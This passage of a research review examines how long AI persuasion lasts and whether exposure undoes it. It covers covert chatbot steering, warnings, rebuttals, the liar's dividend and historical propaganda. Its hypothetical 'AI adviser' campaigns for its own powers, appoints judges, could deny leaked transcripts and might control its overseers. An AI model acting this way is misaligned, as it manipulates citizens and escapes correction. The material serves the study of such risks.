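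Human persuaders have also produced lasting changes through deep canvassing, a kind of doorstep campaigning in which canvassers listen without judging, talk about their own experiences and invite voters to do the same. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which long conversations with canvassers durably changed political attitudes. It is unclear whether the technique itself made the changes last. Chen and colleagues based their chatbot's instructions on training materials from such experiments, and its effect lasted comparatively well, but so did the effect of the video, which involved no listening. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models told to use deep canvassing changed fewer minds than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. That comparison covered only the immediate effect, so it could have missed a slower but more durable change. A stranger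 who comes to the door and listens may also affect people in ways that typed messages do not.

### What might make a change last

A changed opinion may last longer if it rests on new facts. A person who learns why a conspiracy theory cannot be true may find it hard to believe again, whereas someone who merely found an argument appealing can lose interest in it. Facts also strengthen the immediate effect. In the 2025 experiments, telling AI models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than the basic instruction did. In the 2026 experiments, the AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

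Few people could remember 37 claims for ten months, and hearing them in quick succession leaves little time to think. Psychologists have found that opinions tend to fade faster when people adopt them without much thought. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore thought the AI models' effect might fade faster than the human persuaders', but at least as large a share of it remained. People may remember the conclusion they reached and forget the reasons, though the experiment did not test this. If so, correcting the facts later might not change their minds. The participants were also poor at spotting false claims, which were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

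How central a belief is to someone's life probably matters too. Opinions about a presidential candidate are tied to party loyalties, friendships and years of news, which can draw a person back to their original view. The experiments suggest that these ties mainly limit how far people move initially. Lin and colleagues shifted preferences between Harris and Trump by about 3 points, while in a Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs the shift reached double digits, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Yet about a third of the small shift between the candidates lasted a month, close to the share that lasted for British policy issues, so opinions that are harder to change may not return to their original position especially quickly.

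Doubt might last longer than conviction once the persuader stops. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 reduced participants' confidence in their own political views for up to 21 days, but failed to increase their confidence when it argued for those views. A ruler already in office may only need opponents to be unsure.

Acting on a belief could also make it last, because people like to see their past behaviour as justified. The best available test gives this idea little support. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI model or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a control conversation, the AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7. When the participants received another £1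 around four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. However, giving away a few pence leaves a person with much less to justify than joining a movement or denouncing a neighbour does.

### Fading opinions and lasting decisions

Save the Children kept the money from the first round even after the donors' enthusiasm wore off. At 21 pence for each of the 1,528 people in the AI group, it received over £300 that it would not otherwise have received.

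A pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of participants who intended to vote for Harris by about 2 percentage points, and a pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by about 1.4 points. A shift of that size could decide a close election if it lasted until polling day, even if it had faded by the inauguration. A persuader may not even need to change opinions much to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that how much a method of persuasion changed attitudes did not predict how much it changed behaviour, such as signing petitions. The tendency of changed opinions to fade is therefore weak protection against actions that are hard to reverse.

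Suppose 48% of voters in the persuaded country would normally let the AI adviser appoint judges, and a campaign just before a referendum raises this to 53%, so the measure passes. If 40% of the shift remains after a month and 15% after ten months, support falls to 50% and then to just under 49%. By then the adviser has appointed judges to ten-year terms, and repeal requires a two-thirds majority, but only about 51% of voters oppose the measure. If the measure had instead expired after ten months unless voters renewed it, the same loss of support would have ended it, provided the adviser had stopped campaigning.

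## What if the persuader never stops?

In most persuasion experiments, people talk to a chatbot only once. An AI adviser in daily use could raise the same subject again a week later, with a new argument fitted to the person's last answer, and renew the effect before it faded. In theory, such repetition could keep people's opinions far from where they started. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults said they used AI every day. In the best field trial so far, however, a chatbot that argued covertly seldom had a chance to do so.

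### A simple model of repeated persuasion

Suppose each conversation moves a person's opinion by *E* points, and a share *q* of the accumulated change survives until the next conversation. The total is *E* after one conversation and *E* + *qE* after two. After *n* conversations it is

*E*(1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*^(*n*−1)) = *E*(1 − *q*^*n*)/(1 − *q*).

As *n* grows, *q*^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the effect settles at *E*/(1 − *q*) just after each conversation and at *q* times that just before the next.

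For monthly conversations, *E* could be 12.9 points, the immediate effect among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted in 2026. A reasonable *q* is 0.4, roughly the share of the effect that remained after a month when Hackenburg and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2025. The effect is then 12.9 points after the first conversation, 18.1 after the second and 20.1 after the third. It levels off at 21.5 points after each conversation, fading to 8.6 before the next. *E* and *q* come from different studies with different AI models, so these figures are an illustration, not a forecast.

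If the persuader then stops, the effect falls to 8.6 points after one month and 3.4 after two. Repetition has raised the peak but has not made the change more durable, so it will reverse once the persuader stops. That would not hold if part of each effect were permanent. If 15% never faded, which the ten-month follow-up cannot rule out, each conversation would add a permanent 1.9 points, or about 23 points after a year of monthly conversations. Reversibility therefore depends more on the size of any permanent part than on the height of the peak.

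The model assumes that effects add up, that people never tire of the persuader and that nobody argues back. The first assumption has to fail at some point, because with the same rate of fading, weekly conversations would produce an effect of about 68 points and daily ones more than 400, on a 100-point scale. In a more realistic version, each conversation closes a fixed share of the gap between the person's opinion and the persuader's. If that gap starts at 50 points, the effect settles at about 18 points with monthly conversations, 32 with weekly ones and 46 with daily ones.

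Even this version assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) review earlier experiments with partisan news in which a second exposure added less than the first, or nothing. Their own experiment on marijuana legalisation began with 7,393 people, and they concluded that even a study like this would need an unrealistic number of participants to measure properly how effects accumulate, so a failure to detect accumulation is weak evidence that it does not happen.

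There is little evidence on whether people tire of repeated persuasion. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), a fitness study with 31 participants, people who received AI-generated representations of themselves kept up their performance for four weeks, but their rate of improvement levelled off after two. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants' rate of agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over a month of conversations. Some of that increase may have been sensible, since the AI was helping them to spot false news.

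Opposition could matter more than fatigue. If a second AI argued the other side just as well and just as often, the two AIs' effects would roughly cancel, however many conversations each had.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the closest real-world test of these ideas in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited registered voters in three US states and paid them to use it for four weeks to get to know it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The rest kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation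 about basic income.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, those effects were equivalent to changes in support of 1 and 21 percentage points. Weekly surveys showed no clear build-up over time.

This is largely because people rarely talked about anything that led to basic income. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of that group had never seen a mention, so the team added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's version of the platform. By the end, 40% still hadn't seen one. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

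On average, each person in the covert group had about 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. In the model's terms, that is barely more than one dose in eight weeks, so we can learn little from the trial about what happens when doses accumulate. Participants whose earlier chats suggested more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest. Their views moved no further, but even they averaged fewer than two such conversations.

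A pilot study on the same platform gives better evidence of what happens when a persuader drops a subject. For about nine days, the chatbot told some users that social media was good for mental health and gave others a balanced account, and the team paid both groups to bring the subject up. Opinions in the first group shifted by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and about nine weeks after the instruction ended it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants kept using the same chatbot throughout, which suggests that contact with a persuader does not preserve an effect unless the persuader keeps returning to the subject.

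The main trial concerned one issue on which few Americans hold firm views, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. But they may have underestimated what a determined persuader could do. They told the chatbot to be brief and avoid suspicion, and they had no control over what participants read, watched or heard from friends. They also cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the initial effect was so small, which means nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

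Users who received the covert arguments were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. That would worry a company with competitors, but it would matter less to the AI adviser in the persuaded country if its citizens had no alternative. An adviser that people already trusted also might not need to hide its views, since it could wait for people to ask for them.

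How often they would ask is uncertain. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which about 5.75% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss these topics about once every two weeks, though rarely the same issue twice in a row.

### Four weekly debates

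In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each held four conversations, a week apart, with the same AI model on a single subject (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety over mathematics). After each conversation, they rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that many people stayed close to their starting positions even after repeated arguments. Those who reported more change tended to trust AI more, to be more agreeable and outgoing, and to enjoy effortful thinking. If this pattern holds elsewhere, repeated persuasion might firmly convert some people instead of shifting everyone slightly.

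The project is a weak test of a determined persuader, however. The researchers told the AI models to point out fallacies in people's arguments rather than push everyone towards a chosen conclusion, and the platform encouraged participants to challenge the AI. The project had no comparison group that went without these conversations. People are also poor judges of how much their own opinions have changed. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, and those who found the AI tiresome or unconvincing may have dropped out.

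### When people change their source of news

Television offers longer exposure to one-sided information. In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited roughly 800 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel. According to CJR (2022), a journalism magazine, they paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch its rival CNN instead. The paid viewers watched an average of nearly six hours of CNN a week for a month. They learned new facts and their attitudes became more moderate, according to *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the published study. Broockman and Kalla attributed this partly to what each channel left out. They found that networks select information according to whether it helps their own side, as Picot describes in *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

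So years of watching one channel had not made these viewers' opinions permanent. But when the payments ended, most viewers went back to their old viewing habits, and much of the change in their opinions faded. Broockman later said, as PolitiFact reported, that partisan media have power "in part because its consumers don't want to watch alternatives". A persuader may therefore not need to ban its rivals if its audience doesn't want to hear them.

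The first result of an experiment in China, published by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang in 2019, supports the same conclusion. They gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. Access alone had little effect, because few students used it to read politically sensitive news. Chen and Yang then gave some of them temporary incentives to visit foreign news sites. These students kept reading such news after the incentives ended, and the changes in their knowledge, beliefs and political attitudes lasted.

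It is unclear why the Chinese students kept their new habits when most of the American viewers did not. Perhaps the Fox viewers already knew about CNN and had decided against it, whereas the students had underestimated the value of foreign news. If so, a population that has never heard the other side might be easier to win back than one that has learned to distrust it. But the students passed on little of what they learned, so reaching a few people would not be enough to inform a whole country.

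### Personalisation and attachment

Personal information has so far made AI only slightly more persuasive in experiments, though many people worry that an AI that knows someone well could persuade them far more effectively. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave AI models details such as a person's age, party and reasons for their initial opinion. This added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average and never more than 1 point, much less than the gain from telling a model to concentrate on facts. But those models knew only a few details about strangers, and an adviser with years of private conversations to draw on might do better.

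Familiarity with a chatbot may matter more than tailoring its advice. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of each person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it more competent, equally so with all three versions. Since everyone used a chatbot, some of the increase could come from answering the same questions every day.

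Participants also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, unless their chatbot used the questionnaire. The researchers suggest that this version seemed more like a machine and so was a poorer substitute for a person. Five days is a short time, but the finding matters for reversal because friends and experts are among the people most likely to notice that someone's views have shifted and to argue back.

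Some users become attached to a particular AI system and defend it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

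Some of these users preferred GPT-4o's writing or had built their work around it, and nothing suggests that the model organised the campaign. Still, a small, committed minority delayed its removal by about six months. In the pilot study, the shift in opinions about social media had largely faded after nine weeks, but people who rely on an AI system for company have a reason every day to defend it. A society trying to remove such a system could face resistance from people the system had never persuaded of anything political.

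### When reinforcement would block a reversal

Whether repeated persuasion could prevent a recovery depends first on how many people the persuader talks to. A persuader who talks regularly with half the population moves average opinion half as much as one who talks regularly with everybody. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants talked to the AI for a median of 14 minutes, which would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. An AI that people consulted for work, health and schooling would have many more chances to persuade them, if it could turn those conversations towards politics without annoying them.

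Wide reach achieves little if people hear equally good arguments from the other side, so the persuader would also need to be almost the only source they listen to. The Fox viewers and the Chinese students suggest that this does not require total censorship, because indifference or distrust can keep people away from other sources. Having several AI systems to choose from would protect people only if the systems disagreed. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the most persuasive systems, the companies supplying them could decide which positions the systems will argue for.

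The last condition is control over correction. Covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes, and Velez and colleagues argue that independent auditors could detect it by asking the system the same questions over time. Someone would still need the authority to stop it. Suppose the persuaded country had a law that barred its AI adviser from discussing its own powers for three months before any vote on them. In the simple model, if none of the effect were permanent and nobody else repeated the adviser's arguments, an effect of 21.5 points would shrink to about 1.4 by polling day. But the law would be useless if the adviser chose the officials who enforced it.

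## Does revealing AI manipulation undo its effects?

Someone who discovers that an AI has been manipulating people can warn them before or during a conversation that it has a hidden aim, tell them afterwards that it misled them, or rebut its false claims one by one. In experiments, immediate rebuttal has moved beliefs back to where they started and beyond. Warnings usually weaken manipulation without stopping it, and people who learn the truth only afterwards often stick with their choices.

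### Rebutting the claims

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued that the theory was true, and average belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. These participants then read a notice saying that the AI might have used false or invented information, and then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o. This copy had the transcript and the persuader's instructions, and it rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending almost 6 points below its starting level. When the ordinary GPT-4o did the persuading, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

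Participants who were misled and then corrected ended up believing the theory less than they did at the start, but this does not prove that the persuasion had no remaining effect. About 91% of the theories were false, so the correction also gave people good reasons to doubt something they had half believed. Among participants randomly assigned to talk only to a chatbot that argued against their theory, belief fell by 12.1 points. Those who were first misled and then corrected ended up only about half as far below their starting point. Some of this gap may be a lasting effect of the deception, although the two chatbots also had slightly different tasks.

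The circumstances also favoured the correction. It came within minutes, before anyone had repeated the theory to friends or acted on it. Nobody checked whether its effect lasted. Participants seem to have accepted the correction even though it came from another chatbot. Being misled by the first chatbot had raised their trust in AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale, which may have made them more willing to believe the second.

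Deception that relies on true statements is harder to correct because a fact-checker would find little to mark as false. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

### Why choices changed less than ratings

People may keep a choice even after they learn that someone steered them towards it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book using a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people whose chatbot had instructions to promote these books, 61.2% picked one, compared with 22.4% of those whose search engine listed them near the top.

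Participants chose whether to keep their book or take a dollar instead, then chose again after learning which books were sponsored. The share who kept the book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. It fell by 3.2 points where the chatbot had only listed sponsored books first, and by about 5 points where the chatbot had argued for them. Only about a third of participants had kept their book at first, so a 5-point fall is equivalent to about one in seven of those who kept it changing their minds.

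A rating can drop by a few points, but a choice between two options changes only if the person comes to prefer the other one. Someone who values a book at $3, then lowers that to $2 after learning that it was sponsored, will still choose it over a dollar. The disclosure also revealed the chatbot's motive without rebutting its arguments or giving people any reason to think the book was bad, whereas Costello and colleagues rebutted the arguments themselves. Because the alternative was a dollar, the experiment cannot show how many people would have gone back to the book they would otherwise have chosen.

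### Warnings before and during a conversation

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether knowing this makes people harder to persuade. A chatbot argued for a policy in conversations with 1,500 British adults. It shifted their attitudes by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. The shift was 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions to argue for one side and conceal its aim.

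The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of each group, including the unlabelled one, said so afterwards. Labels have also failed on written political messages. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* describes an experiment in which 92% of participants believed the label, but it made the messages no less persuasive.

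Half of the effect remained even when people had read the chatbot's instructions. In the simple model of monthly conversations, halving each conversation's effect halves the level at which opinion settles, from 21.5 points to about 11. This assumes the warning works as well the tenth time as the first, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that users may get used to it.

More detailed warnings have done better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful view, such as favouring risky investments. After its third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then appeared under its manipulative replies, and users could click them to see the manipulative wording, the tactic and the motive. Beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the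 chatbot's goal with the warnings and 15.3 points without them, a reduction of 78%. People who saw the warnings challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and in about 40% they just carried on with the conversation.

The timing of the warning seems to matter too. At the end, Smith and colleagues told everyone about the hidden aim. The average intention to follow the advice then fell from 4.2 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale among people who had seen no warnings, and from 3.2 to 2.8 among those warned during the conversation. The unwarned group therefore remained more willing to follow the advice, even after learning the truth. The researchers did not measure beliefs again, so the disclosure may have corrected beliefs more than it changed intentions.

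Warnings seem to have no effect on some manipulation. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social questions with an AI whose suggestions for finishing their sentences favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and warning them before or after the task made no difference. The same suggestions had less influence when people just read them as plain text. Perhaps people defend an argument more readily once they have written it in their own words, and then feel that a warning about the AI has little to do with them.

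### Why retracted claims keep working

False claims often keep shaping people's reasoning after they have accepted that the claims are false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed cans of paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said that the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when asked why the fire had produced so much smoke.

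The usual explanation is that a retraction leaves part of the event unexplained. If nothing in the cupboard was burning, the smoke has no known cause, so people fall back on the only one they have heard. Johnson and Seifert found that readers relied on the false claim less if the correction also gave another cause, such as evidence of arson. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* reaches the same conclusion from later research, and adds that repetition makes a claim feel truer, even to people who know the subject well.

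This may help explain why the rebuttals in the conspiracy experiments worked so well. One participant's confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the corrector explained that the trails in the sky were condensation. In the persuaded country, citizens who believe that the AI adviser rescued the economy from corrupt officials would need an explanation of why prices had risen, as well as proof that the officials were honest.

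A fake video may be particularly hard to retract because it leaves viewers with a memory of seeing the event. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people AI-generated videos of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression, and the videos influenced viewers even after an explicit warning that they were fake. Attacking the credibility of the person on screen does not seem to strengthen such warnings, according to *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which tested a faked witness statement. Disbelief does not fully protect the victim either. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports on American and Dutch experiments in which viewers found faked videos of politicians far less believable than genuine articles, but the politicians' reputations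 still suffered.

### The cost to trust

People who learn that one AI manipulated them may trust every AI less. After Smith and colleagues revealed the chatbot's aim, participants' agreement that AI assistants are honest about what they are trying to do had fallen by about half a point on a seven-point scale, whether or not they had seen live warnings. Both groups were also less comfortable acting on an AI's advice without checking it. Everyone had been told of the manipulation by then, so the study cannot separate its effect from the effect of hearing about it. But exposing a fault can reduce trust even when nobody has been manipulated. In *GLEaN* (2026), trust in AI outputs fell by about 0.6 standard deviations among people who saw evidence of bias in an image-generating AI.

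Some of this loss is healthy, because people who check advice are harder to deceive. It becomes a problem when they start to reject sound advice too, including advice about how to recover. In the last experiment by Costello and colleagues, a corrective conversation did not undo what people had already learned from accurate arguments against a conspiracy theory. Correcting specific claims may therefore be less likely to make people reject sound advice than a general warning that AI lies.

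### When true evidence looks fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss true evidence as one of them. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. It can work even on people who reason well. Suppose a fifth of a country's ministers take bribes, genuine footage exists of one in ten of those who do, and forged footage exists of one minister in a thousand. A minister who appears in such a video is about 96% likely to be guilty. If forgers target one minister in twenty instead, the figure drops to 42%, and a careful viewer should doubt even a real video.

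*The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), is the best experimental test. It covers five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real scandal in which a politician made offensive remarks. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake and either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents. Among participants who read about the scandal as text, these statements raised support for the politician by 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations compared with no response. In one of the experiments, the share of people who believed the politician had made the remarks fell from 44% to about 35%, though earlier experiments with vaguer questions had found no clear change in belief.

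When the evidence was on video, politicians' claims of fakery helped them in only one of four tests. Trust in the media was no lower after these claims than after silence. A plain denial that did not mention fakes was not measurably less effective than a claim of fakery, so some of the gain may be what politicians have always got from denying things. In a further experiment, the team found that fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

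Schiff and colleagues ran these tests in 2021 and 2022, when few people could make a convincing fake video, so video may offer less protection now. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) suggests why with the case of a public figure in Sudan who dismissed a damaging recording as AI-generated. Most people who responded rejected the excuse, and some argued that AI could not have imitated the inside jokes and local slang, but that argument gets weaker as AI improves. A false claim of forgery may also be useful without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander on trial, who could help his defence by saying that someone cloned the voice in a genuine recording, even if the judges eventually reject the claim.

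### Who could reveal the manipulation?

The experiments in which exposure worked all relied on inside knowledge of the chatbot's instructions or plans. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr quoted the chatbot's real instructions, and the corrector in the conspiracy experiments also had access to the chatbot's instructions. Smith and colleagues took their tags from a plan that the manipulative chatbot wrote before each reply. When two researchers tried to identify its tactics from the conversation alone, they agreed only moderately about what counted as manipulation, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either of them. An AI whose aims emerged by accident in training might have no written instructions to find.

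Rebutting false claims requires less access than exposing a motive. A journalist with a transcript and a good library can show that the AI adviser's unemployment figures were wrong without knowing why it gave them. But people have to believe the journalist. Citizens might well ask the adviser whether the leaked transcript is real, and it could say that the transcript was forged. Schiff and colleagues found that false denials worked best against text evidence, which includes transcripts.

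A second AI could check the adviser's statements much faster than any journalist, but people might not believe its accusations. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people used an AI lie detector to help them judge whether short personal stories were true, and they wrongly rejected its confident judgments that someone was lying. They had no reason to be loyal to the strangers who told the stories, so citizens who had relied on an adviser for years might be even more reluctant to believe an accusation against it.

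Witnesses who speak against their own interests may be more convincing. The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested ways of correcting the false rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. Corrections worked best when they came from a Republican politician, who had reason to let the rumour spread. In the persuaded country, a similar witness might be a minister who owed their job to the adviser, or an engineer who had helped to build it. These witnesses would also have the most to lose by speaking. People could check some of the evidence themselves if they had kept copies of their own conversations, since nobody would need to vouch for those.

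People who rely on another AI for the truth may become worse at judging it themselves. In the month-long study reported in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, an AI helped 67 people tell real news from fake, and their accuracy was 21% higher while they had its help. By the fourth week, their accuracy without help was 15.3% lower than at the start. A country that used a second AI to expose a manipulative one might correct many false beliefs but become less able to notice if the second AI began to deceive it.

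## Do beliefs planted by propaganda or violence last for generations?

The experiments described so far followed people for 18 months at most. A takeover could last for decades and shape children who had never known anything else. Researchers cannot run an experiment on that, so they compare groups with different histories and check whether their attitudes still differ today. They have found traces of propaganda more than fifty years after it stopped, and violence seems to have lasting effects on beliefs too. Claims about effects that last for centuries are much less certain.

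Some of these persistence studies compare birth cohorts, such as people who went to school under a dictatorship and people who started school after it fell. Others compare places. If towns that saw a massacre in 1349 voted differently from their neighbours in 1928, the old hatred may have survived there, but differences in religion, wealth or trade may also explain the vote.

### Children schooled under the Nazis

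Between 1933 and 1945, German schools taught racial hatred in every subject, and children had to join the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, measured the lasting effects of this teaching using surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They defined committed antisemites as people who chose one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

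About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 3.6% of everyone else. The gap was 5.8 percentage points after adjusting for education and other characteristics. It was still 3.9 points when the comparison included only people born before 1950, so old age alone is unlikely to explain it.

People born in the 1920s also held more hostile views on average, but the men were no more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think the most fanatical had died in the war, many of them as volunteers in the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties. In towns with more antisemitic activity, fewer men of this age survived to answer the surveys. If this explanation is right, the surveys understate how many people the Nazis convinced.

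These figures can't be used to calculate what share of people kept their antisemitic beliefs, because nobody asked the same people the same questions in 1945. About nine in ten of those born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites by the time of the surveys, though some may once have been. This group had also lived through bombing, hunger and the Allied occupation as children, and any of these could have affected their views.

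The teaching worked best where it matched what local adults already believed. Voigtländer and Voth measured older prejudice by the votes that purely antisemitic parties won in German elections from the 1890s to 1912. In towns where these parties had won no votes, people born in the 1930s were 4.3 percentage points more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Where the parties had won a tenth of the vote, the estimated difference was about 8.3 points (0.043 + 0.399 × 0.1).

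The effect of Nazi radio seems to have depended on its audience in the same way. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, found that the broadcasts encouraged ordinary people to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities. The effect was strongest in places with a history of antisemitism, and the broadcasts backfired where there was little such history. Before 1933, political news on the radio was hostile to the Nazis and reduced their vote share. According to the team's earlier working paper, that effect disappeared within a month of the Nazis taking over the stations.

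However, Voigtländer and Voth found no sign that children in towns with more radios or cinema seats grew up more antisemitic than other children of their generation. Perhaps broadcasts changed what adults did at the time but had little effect afterward, while years of lessons and youth meetings formed lasting beliefs. The surveys cannot confirm that schools were responsible, because schooling changed everywhere at once and no region kept the old lessons for comparison.

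### Textbooks in China

A reform in China provides that comparison. Between 2004 and 2010, provinces switched at different times to new school textbooks that the government had designed to shape students' political views. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the staggered timing to separate the effect of the books from the effects of other changes. Suppose approval of the government rises by 5 points between one year group and the next in a province that switched, and by 2 points in a province that did not. The estimated effect of the new books is then 3 points.

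Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had studied the new curriculum viewed China's system of government more favourably, were more sceptical of free markets and had different views on democracy. Evidence that they also behaved differently was mixed. The study shows that lessons can change beliefs, but the students attended one of the country's most selective universities and had left school only a few years earlier, so it doesn't show that the change is typical or lasts a lifetime.

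### East Germans and the state

Soviet forces imposed communism on East Germany after the war, and the East German government taught its merits for more than forty years. Protests brought that government down in 1989, but many East Germans kept some of its ideas. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans wanted more redistribution and a larger role for the state than West Germans did. The difference remained after they adjusted for economic incentives, such as poorer people having more to gain from redistribution. It was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

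Views in the east were moving towards those in the west, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the gap would take one to two generations to close. That may have been optimistic, since *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that the gap remained 27 years after reunification and was closing more and more slowly. Changed opinions in the chatbot experiments may similarly fade quickly at first and then slowly. People born in the east after reunification also showed signs of having inherited their parents' preferences.

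East Germans may have learned these views at school, or they may have got used to a state that provided a great deal. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln considered both explanations, according to *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. If habit is enough, rulers can leave lasting beliefs without persuading anyone. If an AI adviser set the budget for twenty years, citizens of the persuaded country might think it reckless to let elected politicians do it, even if the adviser had never argued against it.

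In 2020, however, the economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed that the regions that became East and West Germany already differed in many social and economic ways before the Second World War. About a fifth of East Germany's population also left for the west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who most disliked communism were presumably among the keenest to go. Some of the gap may therefore reflect these earlier differences and who stayed in the east.

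### Beliefs left by violence

People also form beliefs from how others treat them. In 2011 the economists Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon combined historical records of slave shipments with a survey of more than 20,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. Members of ethnic groups that had lost more people to the slave trade were less trusting of relatives, neighbours and local government, over a century after the trade had ended. Kidnappers were often neighbours and sometimes relatives of their victims, so parents would have had good reason to teach their children suspicion. Nunn and Wantchekon concluded that most of the effect came from people's values and beliefs, and less of it from weaker local institutions.

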